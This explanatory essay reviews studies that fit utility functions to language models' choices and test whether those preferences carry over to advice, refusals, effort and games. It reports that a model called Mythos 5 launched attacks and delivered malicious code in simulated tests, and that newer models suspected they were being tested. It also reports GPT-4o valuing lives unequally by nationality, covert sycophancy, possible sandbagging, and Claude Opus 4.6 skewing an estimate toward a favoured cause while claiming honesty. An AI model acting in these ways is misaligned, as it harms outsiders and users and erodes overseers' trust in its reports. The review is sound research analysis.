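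In Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). The situation alone therefore doesn't explain the attack.

Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of runs. The rates for GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 were nearly identical, at 0% and 1%, but their reasoning differed when they held back. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5 mostly described an attack as harmful or out of scope. If those reasons are accurate, GPT-5.5 would attack an easier target more often than Opus 5 would.

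Newer Anthropic models attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect that the scenario was a test of whether they behave as intended. A model that recognises a scenario as a test would act the same way whether its goal was "avoid harming outsiders" or "avoid harming outsiders when this looks like a test". More scenarios that it recognises as tests can't show which goal it has, just as more levels with the coin at the end couldn't have shown what the CoinRun agent would do when the coin moved.

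## Fitting utility functions to the choices of language models

An observer can study a language model's choices by describing two outcomes in words, asking which one the model prefers, and repeating this for thousands of other pairs. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) did this with 23 models and found that a utility function fits the answers well, and that the fit improves as models become more capable. The paper concludes that large models have value systems of their own.

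### From pairs of sentences to a scale

The researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook, or a 10% fall in global poverty. In each prompt, they showed a model two of these outcomes, labelled A and B, and asked which state of the world it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B". They asked about each pair ten times in each order. If the model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for it.

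There are 124,750 possible pairs of 500 outcomes, and the researchers used only 8,965 of them for the fit, about 7%. They picked the pairs adaptively:

1. Compare each outcome with two others at random, and fit provisional utilities.
2. Among the untried pairs, look for those whose provisional utilities are close and whose outcomes have had few comparisons so far.
3. Query a batch of 500 such pairs, refit the utilities, and repeat.

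Once an asteroid impact and a coffee mug have rough positions on the scale, comparing them again would add almost no information. Comparing pairs that are close together on the scale adds more, but those choices are unusually hard to predict, so the researchers tested the finished scale on separate, random pairs.

The choice model is Thurstonian, after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome *x* has a mean utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*). It is as if the system drew a fresh utility for each outcome from a bell curve every time and picked the higher one. The probability that it picks *x* over *y* is

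$$P(x\succ y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y)}}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. If the means are one apart and both variances are 1, the difference between the two draws has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of √2. The probability is then Φ(0.71), or 76%. With variances of 0.25 it would be 92%.

The distances on this scale come from inconsistency in the model's choices. Two outcomes are far apart if the model almost always chooses the same one. If it always chose the same one from every pair, its choices would show only the order of the outcomes, and any numbers in that order would fit. In the paper's first version, Mazeika and colleagues wrote that preferences determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. In the later NeurIPS version, they say more cautiously that preferences determine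 only the order.

### How good is the fit?

For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted the preferred outcome in 92% of the held-out pairs. The researchers also fitted utilities to a simulated model that answers at random.

| | GPT-4o | Random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs predicted correctly | 92.0% | 50.3% |
| Average confidence in the preferred option | 90.3% | 58.7% |
| Triples of outcomes that form a cycle | about 2.5% | about 33% |

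(Random answers have a confidence above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split exactly ten-ten.) Across the models, accuracy on held-out pairs correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The first version of the paper measured fit by log loss and found a correlation of −0.77, which leads to the same conclusion. Mazeika and colleagues report that cycles, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, fall below 1% in the largest models.

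A system with only a rough ranking could still score far above random, though. Suppose it sorted the 500 outcomes into *k* equally large classes, from worst to best, and had only arbitrary preferences within each class. A scale that captured just the classes would correctly predict every choice between classes and half of the choices within them, for an accuracy of 1 − 1/(2*k*). With six classes, that is already 92%. GPT-4o's result is therefore strong evidence of a rough ranking but doesn't establish a fine one.

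Gambles are a more demanding test, because there is no obvious reason why utility differences inferred from a model's inconsistent choices should also follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's rule for gambles. Mazeika and colleagues found that the average gap between a gamble's fitted utility and its expected utility shrank as MMLU scores rose, with a correlation of −0.87. A model might pass this test by multiplying the numbers in the prompt, so they also used events with no stated probabilities, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, and compared these with individual candidates winning. The correlation was weaker, at −0.68. These correlations show that models with higher MMLU scores come closer to maximising expected utility, but they don't measure how close.

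They also tested whether the models valued some outcomes as means to others. In one of 20 small scenarios, Bob has a 70% chance of promotion if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If he isn't promoted, he burns out. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The utilities of more capable models fitted this pattern better (a correlation of −0.56 between MMLU scores and the error). When they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, so that hard work made promotion less likely, the errors were much larger and no longer fell with capability. The models' utilities seem to reflect how the world usually works more than the probabilities stated in a scenario.

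### What one scale can show

A good fit shows that a single scale can order the answers. This result isn't trivial, because random answers fail the test badly and the smallest models do much worse than GPT-4o.

A good fit doesn't show that the scale guides anything beyond these choices. A simple device that rated how pleasant each sentence sounds and named the higher-rated one would also give transitive answers and fit very well. Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the utilities from the models' activations, and in large models the probes worked nearly as well as the fitted scale. This doesn't rule out such a device, because it would have an internal rating too.

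Open-ended questions, such as which painting from a particular museum the model would save from a fire, provide somewhat better evidence. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, which the paper's first version described as "active use" of the utilities. With many paintings to choose from, 60% is far above chance, but naming a favourite painting is close to picking it from a pair. The test shows that the ranking holds when the question format changes, but not that it would influence a model working on some other task.

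The scale also doesn't cover outcomes that nobody has asked about. Both outcomes in each held-out pair already had utilities from other comparisons. The fit consists of 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, and no rule links these numbers to the meaning of the outcomes' descriptions, so a 501st outcome has no place on the scale until someone compares it with the others.

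### Ten lives for one

The most striking results do use a rule. For outcomes of the form "*N* units of *X*", where *X* might be lives saved in some country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

and used it to calculate exchange rates. By this measure, GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The first version's leading example was two lives in Norway for one in Tanzania.

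Such ratios make modest differences look large. If two goods have the same slope *a*, one unit of the first is worth

$$N=e^{(b_1-b_2)/a}$$

units of the second. Take an invented slope of 0.5. A gap of 1.15 between the two curves is then enough for a ratio of ten to one. With unit variances, the same gap means that the model picks one life of the first kind over one of the second 79% of the time. An error of only 0.35 in the gap would double the ratio or halve it. A 79% preference between two human lives is still disturbing, and the fitted curves follow GPT-4o's utilities closely, so the direction of the bias is more secure than its size.

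It is also unclear what the model is comparing. The prompt describes each option as an observation about the state of the world, but doesn't say what the world is otherwise like. Mazeika and colleagues point out that a model which already believes cancer has been cured may give a low utility to news of a cure. Similarly, a model's picture of a country could affect how much it values the news that someone there has been saved. They report little distortion in practice, but nobody elicited these background beliefs the way Yamin and colleagues elicited the medical probabilities, so some of the differences between countries could be differences in belief.

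### Choosing a task and then doing it

A model that picks the kayak doesn't receive one, so its answer is only a stated preference. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models from ten providers choose between two tasks and then start on the one they chose. The most capable models tested were GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken.

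They fitted the choices with a Bradley-Terry model. Each option *i* has a single utility *bᵢ*, and the probability that the system picks the option it sees first is

$$P(\text{first})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_{\text{first}}-b_{\text{second}}+\alpha)}}$$

This model is softmax choice between two options, plus a constant α that accounts for any preference for the first position. Unlike the Thurstonian model, it has no separate variance for each option. Wang and colleagues report utilities in Elo points, the unit of chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one.

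In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. To find out which features of a question made models pick or avoid it, the researchers estimated the effect of each feature with the others held constant. The last column converts the scores into choices.

| Feature of the question | Effect in Elo points | How often models would pick it over a question that differs only in this feature |
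|---|---|---|
| High potential for a helpful answer | +204 | 76% |
| High risk of causing harm | −120 | 33% |
| Honest answer likely to be unwelcome | −310 | 14% |
| Obscene | −463 | 7% |

Wang and colleagues call the aversion to uncomfortable truths "covert sycophancy". They suggest that flattery has become less common, but that models may now avoid saying anything when the truth would be unflattering. Their experiment supports a narrower claim, because each prompt invited the model to pick one of two questions, and skipping the uncomfortable one broke no instruction. It doesn't measure whether a model would evade an uncomfortable question if the user asked only that one.

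In a second experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures or 40. Three tasks were tedious (converting temperatures, converting numbers to Roman numerals, and sorting words alphabetically) and three were creative (writing crossword clues, metaphors, and joke expansions of acronyms). At the same output length, models usually picked the shorter version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative. This gap grew with capability. The correlation was 0.83 among models that always reason before answering, and a less certain 0.58 among those that don't.

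Comparing tasks of equal length rules out a simple dislike of long answers, but avoiding opportunities for error still fits the choices as well as avoiding tedium does. All three tedious tasks have answers that someone could mark right or wrong, and none of the creative tasks do. A model that avoids opportunities for error would also prefer 20 conversions to 40 and have less reason to avoid extra metaphors. A long, varied puzzle with one correct solution would help distinguish the two goals.

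The models also favoured questions that the researchers called "leisure". The researchers let models write about anything they liked, then had a language model invent questions that could have prompted that writing. Nearly every model preferred these to every category of real question, often by hundreds of points. The models may prefer the topics, which tend to be abstract and reflective, or something in the way a language model phrases questions, although the researchers tried to make the questions read like real ones.

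Different models mostly agreed about questions, with a median rank correlation between two models of 0.79 across ten question categories. In the third experiment, which used professional tasks from the benchmark GDPval, the median correlation was between 0.5 and 0.6 across nine industries. Professional and technical services ranked highest and real estate lowest. Agreement was lower for individual items, at 0.63 for questions and 0.46 for tasks.

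The scores for individual items have a weakness that the averages partly hide. The researchers compared the first question in each category only with the first question in the other categories, the second only with the second, and so on, so the data form 20 separate groups of ten questions. Adding 100 points to every score in one group would leave the predicted choices unchanged. Only a penalty on large utilities in the fitting procedure fixes the groups' relative positions. This is another instance of the many-utility-function problem, which a few comparisons between groups would have removed in this case.

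Economists attach consequences to choices to give people a reason to choose what they want. In this design, the only consequence for a language model is which task it does next, which gives it a reason to choose what it wants only if it already cares which task it does. The design is still an improvement for predicting which tasks a model would take on, because researchers can observe the model taking them on.

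### When position decides

The position bias, α in the Bradley-Terry model, was very large for some language models. For Llama 3.3 70B, it was 964 Elo points on the professional tasks, or odds of 257 to one in favour of whichever task came first. If the two tasks in every pair were equally attractive, Llama would pick the second about three times in 720 comparisons. Sonnet 4.5 favoured the second task by 639 points. The models that reason before answering had smaller biases, about 100 points on average, compared with 417 for the rest.

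With biases this large, an observer who always listed the options in the same order would mostly be measuring the effect of the order. Asking in both orders reveals the problem. When Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o choose between $3,000 and a car, it answered "A" whichever option came first. With $10,000 it picked the money both times, and with $1,000 it picked the car both times. They conclude that models have learned to express indifference by always answering "A". As evidence, they show that averaging over the two orders makes the fitted utilities considerably more accurate.

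A constant bias towards A would explain the same facts more simply, since it would decide close calls but be overridden by a strong preference. GPT-4o might then slightly prefer the car to $3,000 without its answers ever showing it. This matters because averaging over the two orders can hide real preferences. Suppose a model's utility for the car is 1 higher than for the money. Under softmax, an unbiased model would pick the car 73% of the time. With a bias of 4 towards the first option, it picks the car 99.3% of the time when the car comes first and 4.7% of the time when it comes second. The average is 52%, which looks like indifference. Fitting a position term can recover the 73%, but it may take far more than 20 answers.

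Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, measured the bias more directly. They asked 12 models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. For the seven models with public weights, they could calculate the probability of each letter from the model's output scores, without repeated sampling. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one label, and several gave it nearly all the probability.

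The same models were highly consistent about portfolios that differed. All of them always favoured a portfolio with a higher return and a lower risk, and their rankings were transitive in 86% to 100% of the triples that tested this. Buchanan and Foster then counted how often a model with public weights favoured the same position in both orders of a pair. The model never did this when one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It did so in 14% of pairs when the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% when its fitted utilities for the two portfolios were about equal. This supports the simpler explanation of "always A", that position matters most when preferences are weak.

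Letting a model reason before it chooses does not reliably reduce position bias. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in all four and changed direction in one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the odds in favour of the first option rose from about 1.2 to about 14. Wang and colleagues found smaller biases in reasoning models, but those models were trained to reason and were mostly more capable, so both results can be right.

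In nearly all these experiments, the first option was also labelled A, so the results don't show whether the models favour the position or the letter. Buchanan and Foster found no meaningful difference when they used random labels, which suggests that the models favour the position. An observer could check by listing B first.

### A useless third option and a change of wording

Bradley-Terry and softmax models assume that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. Buchanan and Foster tested this by adding a third portfolio that was worse than both others in return and risk. No sensible investor would pick it, so adding it shouldn't change the odds between the original two. Their average score corresponds to a 15-fold change in those odds for Gemma 4, about a sixfold change for GPT-4o, and only about a 17% change for Llama 3.1 8B. The models' rankings are fairly stable,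 but the strength of their preferences isn't. Exchange rates depend on that strength, so a rate from one set of options may not hold in another.

Buchanan and Foster also prove that choosing a token by softmax is mathematically equivalent to maximising a utility with random noise. As a claim about goals this is as empty as a path-copying function, because it would hold for any scores a model produced. The content comes from their second step, where one formula has to explain the scores in hundreds of prompts:

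$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2)$$

Here μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent, and β measures risk aversion (it isn't the β of softmax). All 12 models had a positive β, from 0.003 to 0.011, and differences within this range can change which portfolio a model prefers. For example, if one portfolio has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30%, and another has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, a model prefers the safer one when β exceeds 4/864, or about 0.0046. Based on their fitted values, Qwen 3 8B would choose the riskier portfolio and GPT-4o the safer one.

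The formula explained at least about 89% of the variation in the scores of the models with public weights. To check that the method can find a utility function where there is one, Buchanan and Foster trained one version of Llama 3.1 8B towards a β of 0.0045 and another towards 0.0001. When they fitted the formula to new choices, they recovered values of 0.00456 and 0.000087.

But the untrained model's β depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. The next table shows the fitted values for three prompts that describe the same portfolios.

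| Model | Original wording | Compact list | Reworded sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 |

In the choice above, Llama would take the safe portfolio under the original wording and the risky one when the same numbers appeared in a compact list. Gemma was much more stable, but its odds changed the most of any model's when a useless option was added, so passing one test of stability does not guarantee passing another.

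Mazeika and colleagues report much more reassuring results. They repeated their questions to GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini in seven languages, with typing errors, and with different phrasings and option labels. The fitted utilities correlated strongly across all these variations. The two findings are compatible. A correlation over a mixed list of outcomes depends mainly on the large differences, and rewording a question is unlikely to make a model prefer an asteroid impact to a kayak. Risk aversion depends on finer trade-offs, where a small shift can reverse the choice. A high overall correlation is therefore weak evidence for any particular exchange rate.

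### When "it depends" is an option

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, studied what happens when a model can decline to choose, which none of the prompts so far allowed. They asked 24 models to rank 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, by comparing them in pairs. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system has to choose between two actions that serve different values. They call the answers to the comparisons stated and the answers to the dilemmas revealed, though the dilemmas are hypothetical and the models didn't have to act on their choices.

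When the models could also answer "equal" or "it depends", they did so in 48% to 100% of the abstract comparisons. A forced choice would have turned these answers into preferences. The researchers then discarded the neutral answers, ranked the values using the rest, and measured how well the two rankings agreed.

- With forced choices in both parts, the rank correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2.
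- With neutral answers allowed only in the abstract comparisons, it rose to about 0.7. The correlation rose for other models too.
- With neutral answers allowed in both parts, the correlation for many models was close to zero or negative.

An observer could therefore report that models mostly live up to their stated values or that they don't, depending on which answers the prompts allowed. The rise to 0.7 makes sense because discarding neutral answers leaves the comparisons on which the model has a firm view. The later fall is harder to interpret. Some models gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas, so their rankings were based on the few that remained, which were probably unusual. A low correlation in that case mostly reflects too little data.

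"It depends" is also different from indifference. Someone might put privacy above truthfulness when asked about a patient's records, but truthfulness above privacy in a courtroom. That person has a clear preference in each situation but no general ranking of the two values. Recording the answer as a 50–50 split, as one would for indifference, would put both values at the same point on the scale and wrongly predict that the person is equally likely to choose either one in each situation. The prompts made such preferences harder to detect by offering "it depends" and "I cannot decide" as a single option.

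### Who decides what a question is about?

We can't tell from the choices alone which feature of an option attracted the model. The −310 for uncomfortable truths depends on how the questions were labelled, and in the main analysis each model labelled them itself. The 20 models agreed moderately on the labels, scoring 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, with scores for individual features ranging from 0.30 to 0.82. When the researchers replaced each model's own labels with the most common label, the new effects had a correlation of only 0.64 with the old ones, and the effect for uncomfortable truth was among those that changed most.

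Wang and colleagues think this strengthens their case, because models avoid the questions they themselves label uncomfortable, even when other models disagree. That interpretation is reasonable, but the same model produces both the label and the choice. Whatever makes it avoid a question, such as a sensitive topic, might also make it more likely to label the honest answer as unwelcome, in which case the discomfort would not be the cause of the avoidance. The industry labels have a related problem. Real estate tasks differ from professional services tasks in many other ways, including the documents they involve and the kind of output they require, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such features could be driving the preferences.

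Editing the questions would provide better evidence than relabelling them. A researcher could write two requests for feedback on a business plan that differ only in one figure, which makes the plan viable in one version and hopeless in the other. The researcher could then have models choose between each version and the same unrelated question. If models picked the version with the viable plan much more often, the most likely reason would be that the other version calls for an unwelcome answer.

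## Whether fitted utilities predict what language models do

Most of the evidence that utility functions fit language models comes from predicting more choices of the same kind they were fitted to. But a goal should also affect other behaviour. If a model has the goal that giant pandas survive, that goal should affect more than which of two sentences about pandas the model picks.

### What a transfer test needs

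In a transfer test, the observer fits utilities in one setting, uses them to predict behaviour in a second, and then checks the predictions. The conditions in the second setting should differ from one another only in the outcome at stake.

These tests often find no effect, which can mean either that the preferences have none in that setting or that the test was too insensitive to detect it. A positive control, which is a change that should affect the behaviour if anything does, helps to distinguish the two. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a model's preferences affect its work, and the test has a 5% false alarm rate. A null result lowers that probability to about 10% if the test would detect a real effect 90% of the time, but only to about 49% if it would detect one 10% of the time.

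Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, used this idea to choose their tasks. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, they first tried the strongest appeal for effort they could think of on the science, mathematics and programming benchmarks GPQA, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench, and scores didn't improve. On LiveCodeBench, models solved 57.7% of problems when success would lead to an outcome they preferred, 59.5% when it would lead to one they ranked low, and 57.3% when nothing was at stake. The lack of a clear difference means little, since even a direct appeal had no effect there. They therefore switched to tasks that involved writing, where an appeal did work.

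### Offering a model what it prefers

Zhou and Ackerman tested seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but none of the most capable ones. They fitted utilities to each model's forced choices in four domains: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and political policies. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and 88.9% in the worst case.

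The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese. The researchers told them that each text was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won. For an essay on replacing street parking with bike lanes, the outcome might be saving 60 giant pandas. Each of the 8,400 comparisons paired a text written for an outcome in the top third of the model's own ranking with one written for an outcome in the bottom third. Three other language models judged the two texts in both orders, without knowing which outcomes were attached to them.

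The researchers ran several other contrasts on the same tasks. The percentages leave out ties.

| Text expected to be better, or harmful condition | Compared with | Share of comparisons won | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Preferred outcome | Healthcare at a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Explicit request for maximum effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
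| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The request for effort produced a reliable improvement in 25 of the 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks. The world-class role did so in 10, and the preferred outcome did so in none.

The lack of a significant result in any of the 28 cells is weaker evidence than it seems. Each cell had 300 comparisons, and more than half of all comparisons ended in a tie. After correcting for 28 tests, a preferred outcome would have had to win roughly 63% of a cell's 140 or so decisive comparisons to reach significance. The pooled interval is better evidence because it makes a win rate much above 54% unlikely. Even at 53.6%, the preferred side would win only about three more of every hundred comparisons, including ties, than the other side.

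The texts support the same conclusion. When asked for more effort, models wrote incident reports that were 66 words longer on average, and essays with rarer words and deeper arguments. But no measured feature of the texts differed reliably between preferred and dispreferred outcomes.

Some of the preferences tested were ones that developers would presumably welcome. In the religion domain, each model's three favourite outcomes saved 1,000 people and its three least favourite saved one person. Many comparisons therefore tested whether a model writes better to save many lives than to save a few.

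### Why the prize made no difference

The models may not have believed in the prize, as a commenter on the forum post objected. The reply noted that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did change the writing, and that the models' reasoning rarely showed suspicion. The evidence from reasoning is useful but limited, since the main experiment ran without visible reasoning. The change in writing is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model trained to avoid anything related to bioweapons may write worse when a prompt mentions them, whether or not it believes that anyone will build one.

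*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence against disbelief. In its experiment, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models shifted their estimates towards the good cause. In one run, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and revised its estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while insisting that it was being honest. Promised consequences can therefore influence an answer even in an artificial prompt. But the models were mostly different from those in the essay experiment, and the estimate alone decided the bet, whereas a better essay only improves the chance of winning.

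The models may also have been doing their best already. The request for effort improved the texts, but such a request also tells a model what kind of text the user wants. A model that thought a plain essay was the right response might change its mind when told not to write a "merely adequate" one, without trying any harder. The world-class role could work in the same way. The controls show that the quality could change and that the judges could detect it, but they don't quite show that a stronger motive would have changed it.

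Another problem is that pairwise choices don't fix the zero point of a utility function. A model might rank saving one cockroach far below saving 60 pandas and still assign both outcomes positive utility. If effort had no disutility, it would then work equally hard for either. Zhou and Ackerman largely address this problem by also comparing outcomes with a competition in which nothing was at stake. Across the range of utilities, more valued outcomes brought no reliable improvement over that baseline, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't reliably improve performance.

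The remaining explanation is that these preferences guide choices but not effort. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split in five older models. Promising a $1,000 reward for one of two tasks made models more likely to choose that task. Once they were working, encouragement and rewards had mixed effects on the quality of their work, but telling them the task was meaningless reliably lowered it.

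Nahum and colleagues also asked models to rate their motivation for each task from 0 to 100. The ratings predicted which tasks the models chose, and had a correlation of 0.33 with the judged quality of the work. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman's null result, because they held the task fixed and changed only the prize. When the tasks differ, a model may rate its motivation high for explaining code and low for counting to a billion because it predicts that it will do the first well and the second badly.

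In both studies, it was easier to make the work worse than to improve it by offering something good. The main comparison hints at the same pattern. The preferred side won 57.3% of the tenth of comparisons with the largest utility gaps. The forum post attributes this result to the policy domain, where models seemed to write worse for policies they ranked very low, such as a total ban on abortion, and no better for the ones they favoured. Fitted utilities might therefore predict worse work on the options a model ranks lowest, even if they don't predict better work on its favourites.

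### Advice, refusals and random picks

Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned preferences are not necessarily a safety concern, since they don't motivate behaviour. Such preferences may not affect how hard a model tries, but they can still do harm by influencing its choices, and models make many choices for their users.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five models from two unnamed providers. They asked each model which it preferred in every pair of 72 possible donation recipients, and separately had it rank 36 of them. The two rankings correlated at 0.91 to 0.92. They then tested, in new conversations, whether these preferences affected three kinds of behaviour.

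| Behaviour | How the researchers measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donation advice | Which of two recipients a user should support | Correlation with preferences of 0.94 to 0.98 |
| Donation advice | How to divide $100,000 among 36 recipients | Correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 |
| Refusal to advise | Attempts needed to get an answer, up to 100 | More refusals for less-preferred recipients, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83 |
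| Reading comprehension | Accuracy when a correct answer would earn a donation for a recipient | Better for preferred recipients in two models, worse in one, no clear effect in two |
| Longer tasks with tools | Success on research questions (GAIA) and hacking challenges (Cybench) | No significant effect |

Asking for donation advice ("Which should I support?") calls for nearly the same judgement as the original question ("Which do you prefer?"), and the researchers' prompt acknowledged that the decision was subjective. The correlation shows that the ranking holds when the question is reworded and asked in a new conversation, and that users would receive advice based on it.

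Refusals are further from the original question, because nobody asked the models to express a preference by refusing. The reasons the models gave also varied with how they ranked the recipient. In three models, 51% to 61% of refusals involving the least-preferred quarter of recipients described the decision as personal, compared with 96% to 99% for the most-preferred quarter. The experiment shows a correlation, and Slama and colleagues describe it as one. A controversial recipient could prompt both a low ranking and a refusal without either causing the other.

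The effects on performance were tiny. In the model with the clearest effect, accuracy rose from 88.9% for the least-preferred recipients to 89.5% for the most-preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427. Another model tended to do slightly worse for recipients it preferred and refused more often when they stood to benefit. A general tendency to work harder for preferred recipients wouldn't produce that pattern.

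The null results on longer tasks are hard to interpret. Slama and colleagues used only the five most-preferred and five least-preferred recipients, with 53 GAIA tasks, 16 Cybench tasks and five runs of each combination. By a rough calculation, this design would often miss a difference of less than four or five percentage points on GAIA, or eight to ten on Cybench. It couldn't have detected an effect as small as the one in reading comprehension. They also didn't show that any prompt could improve these scores, and Zhou and Ackerman's experience with benchmarks suggests that this can't be assumed. Nor did they directly measure sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), so their results don't rule it out.

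A stricter test is to forbid the model to use its preferences. Betley and colleagues had models rate 100 weekend activities from 0 to 100 and, in separate conversations, asked them to pick one of two activities completely at random. If the models had complied, how often they picked each activity would not have correlated with its rating. For GPT-5.5, the correlation was 0.82.

The researchers then gave the model a tool that reported the time to a millionth of a second, which it could have used to choose at random. The correlation was still 0.53, because the model often set its rule for turning the digits into a choice only after seeing them. With a coin-flipping tool, where heads naturally means the first option, the correlation fell to 0.14. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no bias at their highest reasoning setting.

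This is better evidence of transfer than the donation advice, because the user had asked the model to leave its preferences out. The ratings might still reflect what the model thinks is good for the user rather than what it prefers. Betley and colleagues collected separate ratings of user welfare and found that the preference ratings usually explained the picks better, but the two sets of ratings were too similar to determine which explanation was right.

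They also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. If that result holds up, the split between choice and effort is not general. It may depend on whether extra effort visibly advances the outcome, as persisting with a transfer does, or only improves the odds in a contest.

### From questionnaires to games

Preferences may also fail to transfer because several conflict in the new setting, or because the model plans badly there. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tried to allow for both. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B complete 15 questionnaires and choice tasks, most adapted from behavioural economics, and play three games. Contributions to a common fund benefit the other player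 in the first game and reduce the risk of a shared loss in the second. In the third, the players draw on a resource that can collapse.

Each game lasted up to five rounds, and the model had 10 tokens to use in each round. Its partner followed a fixed rule that the researchers disclosed. They described preferences in both settings with the same utility function, shown here without its constant scale:

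$$U=\theta_m\left[(1-\theta_a)X+\theta_a Y\right]-\theta_{eq}\,|X-Y|+\theta_{env}E$$

*X* is the model's earnings, *Y* is the partner's, and *E* is an environmental outcome. The weights describe how much money, inequality and the environment count in the model's utility, and θₐ is the share of the weight on money that goes to the partner's earnings.

The choice model allows for several kinds of imperfection. It starts with softmax and adds a discount for later rounds and a tendency to repeat (or avoid) the last move. The probability of an action is then

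$$P(a)=(1-\varepsilon)\left[(1-\omega)\,p_{\text{full}}(a)+\omega\,p_{\text{one}}(a)\right]+\frac{\varepsilon}{|A|}$$

Here $p_{\text{full}}$ is the probability if the model plans to the end of the game, $p_{\text{one}}$ is the probability if it considers only the current round, ω is how often it does the latter, and ε is how often it acts at random.

On the questionnaires, with no instructions about what to value, all three models gave their partner's earnings about as much weight as their own, so θₐ was about 0.5. In the games, it was close to 0. The difference matters in practice. Suppose each token contributed to the common fund returns 0.6 to the model and gives 0.7 to the partner (these figures are invented). If the model cares only about money, contributing a token changes its utility by

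$$-0.4\,(1-\theta_a)+0.7\,\theta_a$$

This is +0.15 at θₐ = 0.5, so the model should contribute everything, and −0.4 at θₐ = 0, so it should contribute nothing. The weight on the environment was also lower in the games, and was close to 0 in the resource game.

Poor planning can't be the whole explanation. Abels and colleagues analysed the last round separately, and even with no future to plan for, the models earned more for themselves than the questionnaires predicted. The games may have cued them to play to win, or the questionnaires may have cued them to sound considerate. A version with the same payoffs but no mention of a game or survey might help separate these explanations.

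Preferences fitted in one game did better at predicting play in another. The researchers gave the models 23 sets of instructions about what to value, such as caring only about the environment. They then applied the preferences and imperfections fitted in one game to another without refitting. The resulting predictions usually matched the model's actual move at least as often as predictions that assumed it followed its instructions perfectly.

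This is real transfer, but it is weaker evidence about a model's own values than it might seem. The same instructions applied in both games, so consistent play partly shows that the models followed them consistently. Even then, models told to care only about the environment had fitted environmental weights of 0.88 and 0.99 in the two contribution games but 0.42 in the resource game. The researchers also transferred both the preferences and the imperfections, so a successful prediction can't be credited to the preferences alone. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that fitting the two together doesn't separate them uniquely. For example, a model that contributes little may be selfish or may be ignoring later rounds.

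### Would a model choose differently if it recognised the test?

In all these experiments, a model might recognise the prompts as research. Slama and colleagues cite work from 2025 showing that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often recognised alignment tests, but they say it is unclear how recognition would affect their results. In the replays of the 2026 hacking incident, the newer models behaved better and were more suspicious, but this doesn't establish that suspicion caused the better behaviour.

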